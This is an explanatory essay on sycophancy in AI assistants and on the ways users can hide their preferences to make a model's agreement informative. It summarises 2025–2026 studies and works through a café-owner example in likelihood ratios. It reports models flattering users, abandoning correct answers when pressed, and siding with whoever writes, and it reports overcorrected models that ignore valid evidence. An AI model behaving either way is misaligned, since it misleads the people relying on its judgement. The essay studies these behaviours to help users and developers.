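Users have to discount an AI's agreement only because they have revealed, or hinted at, the answer they want. If they hide their preference, the AI's agreement can be strong evidence again. Tests on models support several ways to hide it, such as asking a neutral question or describing a quarrel from the other person's side. However, researchers do not appear to have tested whether people who use these methods make better judgements. The closest evidence from people comes from a number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, in which participants did best when the examples did not depend on their guess.

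### Withholding one's opinion

Suppose the café owner sends the half-sycophantic assistant a plan without revealing whose it is or what answer they hope for. If the assistant then always gives its honest assessment, the likelihood ratio of its approval rises from 1.58 back to 4.5, and approval raises the owner's confidence from 60% to 87% instead of to 70%. That is enough to justify signing the lease in the earlier example. The owner also no longer needs to know how sycophantic the assistant is.

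This fails if the assistant guesses what the owner wants and answers to match. If it did so in half its replies, guessing at random, it would approve 70% of good plans and 35% of bad ones, a ratio of only 2. The ratio for its objections would rise from 0.125 to 0.46, making them weaker evidence, because some would now come from its guesses and not from judging the plan. People who ask about a plan usually hope it is good, so the assistant may well guess correctly, which brings the ratio for its approval back to 1.58.

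Even a question that seems neutral can make a yes more likely. Parikh asked models about both options in each pair, in separate conversations. A model that consistently preferred one option in each pair would say yes half the time. On average, models said yes to questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. They must often have approved both names, so a yes to the second question is weak evidence that a name is the better one. When the first question also mentioned the alternative name, models said yes only 31% of the time. The café owner could instead ask which of two streets is better without naming a favourite, but Parikh tested only yes-or-no questions.

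### Asking instead of telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how the form of a message affects sycophancy. It used 40 yes-or-no questions without a clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. It also used ten versions of each question that asserted an answer, five affirming the claim and five denying it. Each set of five had a plain statement, a belief ("I believe"), a conviction ("I am convinced"), and third-person forms of the belief and the conviction ("the user believes").

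GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered the resulting 440 messages ten times. Two AI graders scored the replies from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, and the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty, but most of the increase came between a plain statement and "I believe", and being "convinced" added little more.

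Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements, beliefs and convictions. The table converts their estimates into the fall in the odds that a reply would score above any given level:

| Change | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Have the model rephrase the message as a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Have a second model rephrase it, and show the first model only the question | 81% |

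The last method comes closest to withholding an opinion, because the opinion never reaches the answering model. Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" helped much less, cutting the odds by about 21%.

Some of the gap between questions and statements may come from the measure, since a neutral question states no opinion for the reply to agree with. The questions had no correct answers, so the study does not show that the replies became more accurate. Two of the three models were also the graders, and each test was a single message.

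Users can't rely on sounding unsure as a substitute for asking neutrally. Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?" in 103 of 106 models, by 27 points on average.

Other people's opinions can also influence the reply. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed wrong answers from neutral third parties, though less often than those from the user. If the café owner writes "my accountant likes this street", the assistant's agreement may just repeat the accountant's opinion. The owner could leave that opinion out of the prompt and combine it with the assistant's afterwards.

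### Hiding which side one is on

Users can describe their own quarrel as if it were someone else's. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 online posts about personal conflicts. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions, then sent the same post as if the user had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld its criticism from the user in 28% of the cases where it had criticised the narrator, and Llama 3.3 did so in 46%, with the other models in between. Llama made the opposite change in only 4% of cases, and Claude never did. Information about the user's emotional state widened the gap for most models, especially if the user was lonely or distressed.

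Some of the gap may be due to only the first version asking for an evaluation. The criticism was also not necessarily correct. Claude blamed the narrator in 94% of the posts and Qwen in 58%, so at least one must often have been wrong.

A stronger check is to tell the story from both sides in separate conversations. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts and asked for a one-word verdict on each account. The table shows how often each model told both people that they were not at fault, in its consumer app and through the interface that developers use:

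| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Asking again from the same side would rarely have exposed the problem. When Klem and Peters repeated the whole test three times in the apps, 91% of the results were the same each time. The two columns also differ greatly, so tests through the developer interface, which most researchers use, may not reflect what ordinary users see.

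The café owner could use this check by writing a second message as a business partner who hopes to avoid the lease. Suppose the assistant has one honest opinion of the plan but automatically sides with the writer in half of its conversations. There are three possible results:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Owner's confidence, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| It approves the plan in both conversations | 4.5 | 87% |
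| It rejects the plan in both conversations | 0.125 | 16% |
| It agrees with each writer | 1 | 60% |

If the assistant approves the plan both to a writer who supports it and to one who opposes it, the approval counts fully as evidence, because automatic agreement would never lead it to approve a plan the writer opposes. But half the time the assistant agrees with each writer, and then the plan's owner learns nothing about the plan.

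The check can fail if the user writes a weak case for the other side, because even an honest AI would then favour the user both times. A changed verdict also does not prove sycophancy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the narrator's point of view could reverse a model's verdict on the same conflict. In a scenario about a girlfriend who drank caffeinated tea despite her anxiety, 24 of the 26 changed verdicts moved blame onto the narrator, the opposite of what flattery would produce.

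### Keeping the first answer and starting afresh

Users who want to discuss their own opinion can first ask for the AI's answer and write it down, because a model may give up a correct answer when the user suggests a different one. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models questions from four datasets. When a model answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" On average across the datasets, the most resistant model gave up its correct answer in 17% of cases and the least resistant in 74%. Larger models may give in less often.

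The first answer can still be poor if the AI lacks facts that only the user knows. Users can supply the facts and hold back their conclusion, but a one-sided selection of facts may reveal the conclusion anyway.

If the user has already revealed an opinion, a new conversation removes it only if the assistant has no memory of the old one. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which users expressed mistaken views, then asked the models related questions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 gave the answer that matched the user's mistake on questions it had otherwise answered correctly:

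| What the model received | Moral questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from the memory system Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Mem0's notes did more harm than the full conversation, probably because they kept the user's claims and left out the assistant's corrections. Mem0's effect on moral questions was much smaller in conversations where the user admitted the mistake. Mem0 is a separate product, so the memory features in popular assistants may behave differently.

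Profiles based on real conversations can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 people. Adding a profile drawn from a person's chats increased excessive agreement in personal advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. Turning off memory may therefore also help a user who wants a fresh opinion, although none of these studies tested that setting in a commercial assistant.

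### When training overcorrects

Developers could spare users this effort by making models less sycophantic, but a model that never changes its answers is not useful either. Ma and colleagues distinguish unsupported yielding, where a model abandons a correct answer under pressure alone, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer in response to evidence. Training should reduce unsupported yielding without preventing rational updating.

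Training one model to keep correct answers under pressure reduced its unsupported yielding on a fact-checking task by 33 percentage points. But it also reduced the model's rational updating by 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note, and by 49 when the user presented it as their own claim. Across the four models and four datasets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but in nine of those it also weakened at least one of these two kinds of updating. Training models both to resist pressure and to update on evidence worked better but still failed to improve both in seven cases.

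Sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable corrections may be hard to separate because they partly depend on the same components of a model. Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 of the billions of numerical weights in each of two small models, choosing weights that supported sycophancy. The models then also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar side effect in frontier models, so a user who adds one may also make the assistant less likely to accept reliable corrections.

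Overcorrection can weaken disagreement as evidence. If a model objects automatically to some plans, its first objection deserves less weight, as in the earlier example. If it ignores new evidence, its refusal to withdraw an objection deserves less weight too. Suppose the assistant objects to the café's location, and the owner counts passers-by and reports the result. At this point the owner is 50% sure of the plan. An assistant that weighs the count honestly would withdraw its objection for 70% of good plans and 10% of bad ones:

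| Assistant | Owner's confidence if it withdraws the objection | Owner's confidence if it keeps the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Always weighs the evidence honestly | 88% | 25% |
| Gives in automatically half the time | 61% | 25% |
| Refuses to change its mind half the time | 88% | 41% |

An owner who has learned to use the sycophantic assistant in the second row is swayed little when it withdraws an objection and a lot when it keeps one after seeing new evidence. If an update makes the assistant stubborn, like the one in the third row, the owner would give too little weight to a withdrawn objection and too much to one it keeps. The owner would be only 61% sure after a withdrawal, when 88% is justified, and would fall to 25% after a refusal to withdraw, when 41% is justified.

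Users may need to discount even one model's agreement by different amounts, depending on how they phrase the question. Some of the recent models in Parikh's tests resisted "right?" but gave in when users said they had settled on a choice. Both phrasings reveal the same preference, so these models seem to have become resistant to the wording "right?" without becoming less sycophantic in general. Parikh could not determine whether training against sycophancy caused this.

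Developers could help users adjust by reporting both how often a model accepts good corrections and how often it resists bad ones. *SycoBench-600*, a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions, measured both and found large differences among seven widely used assistants.
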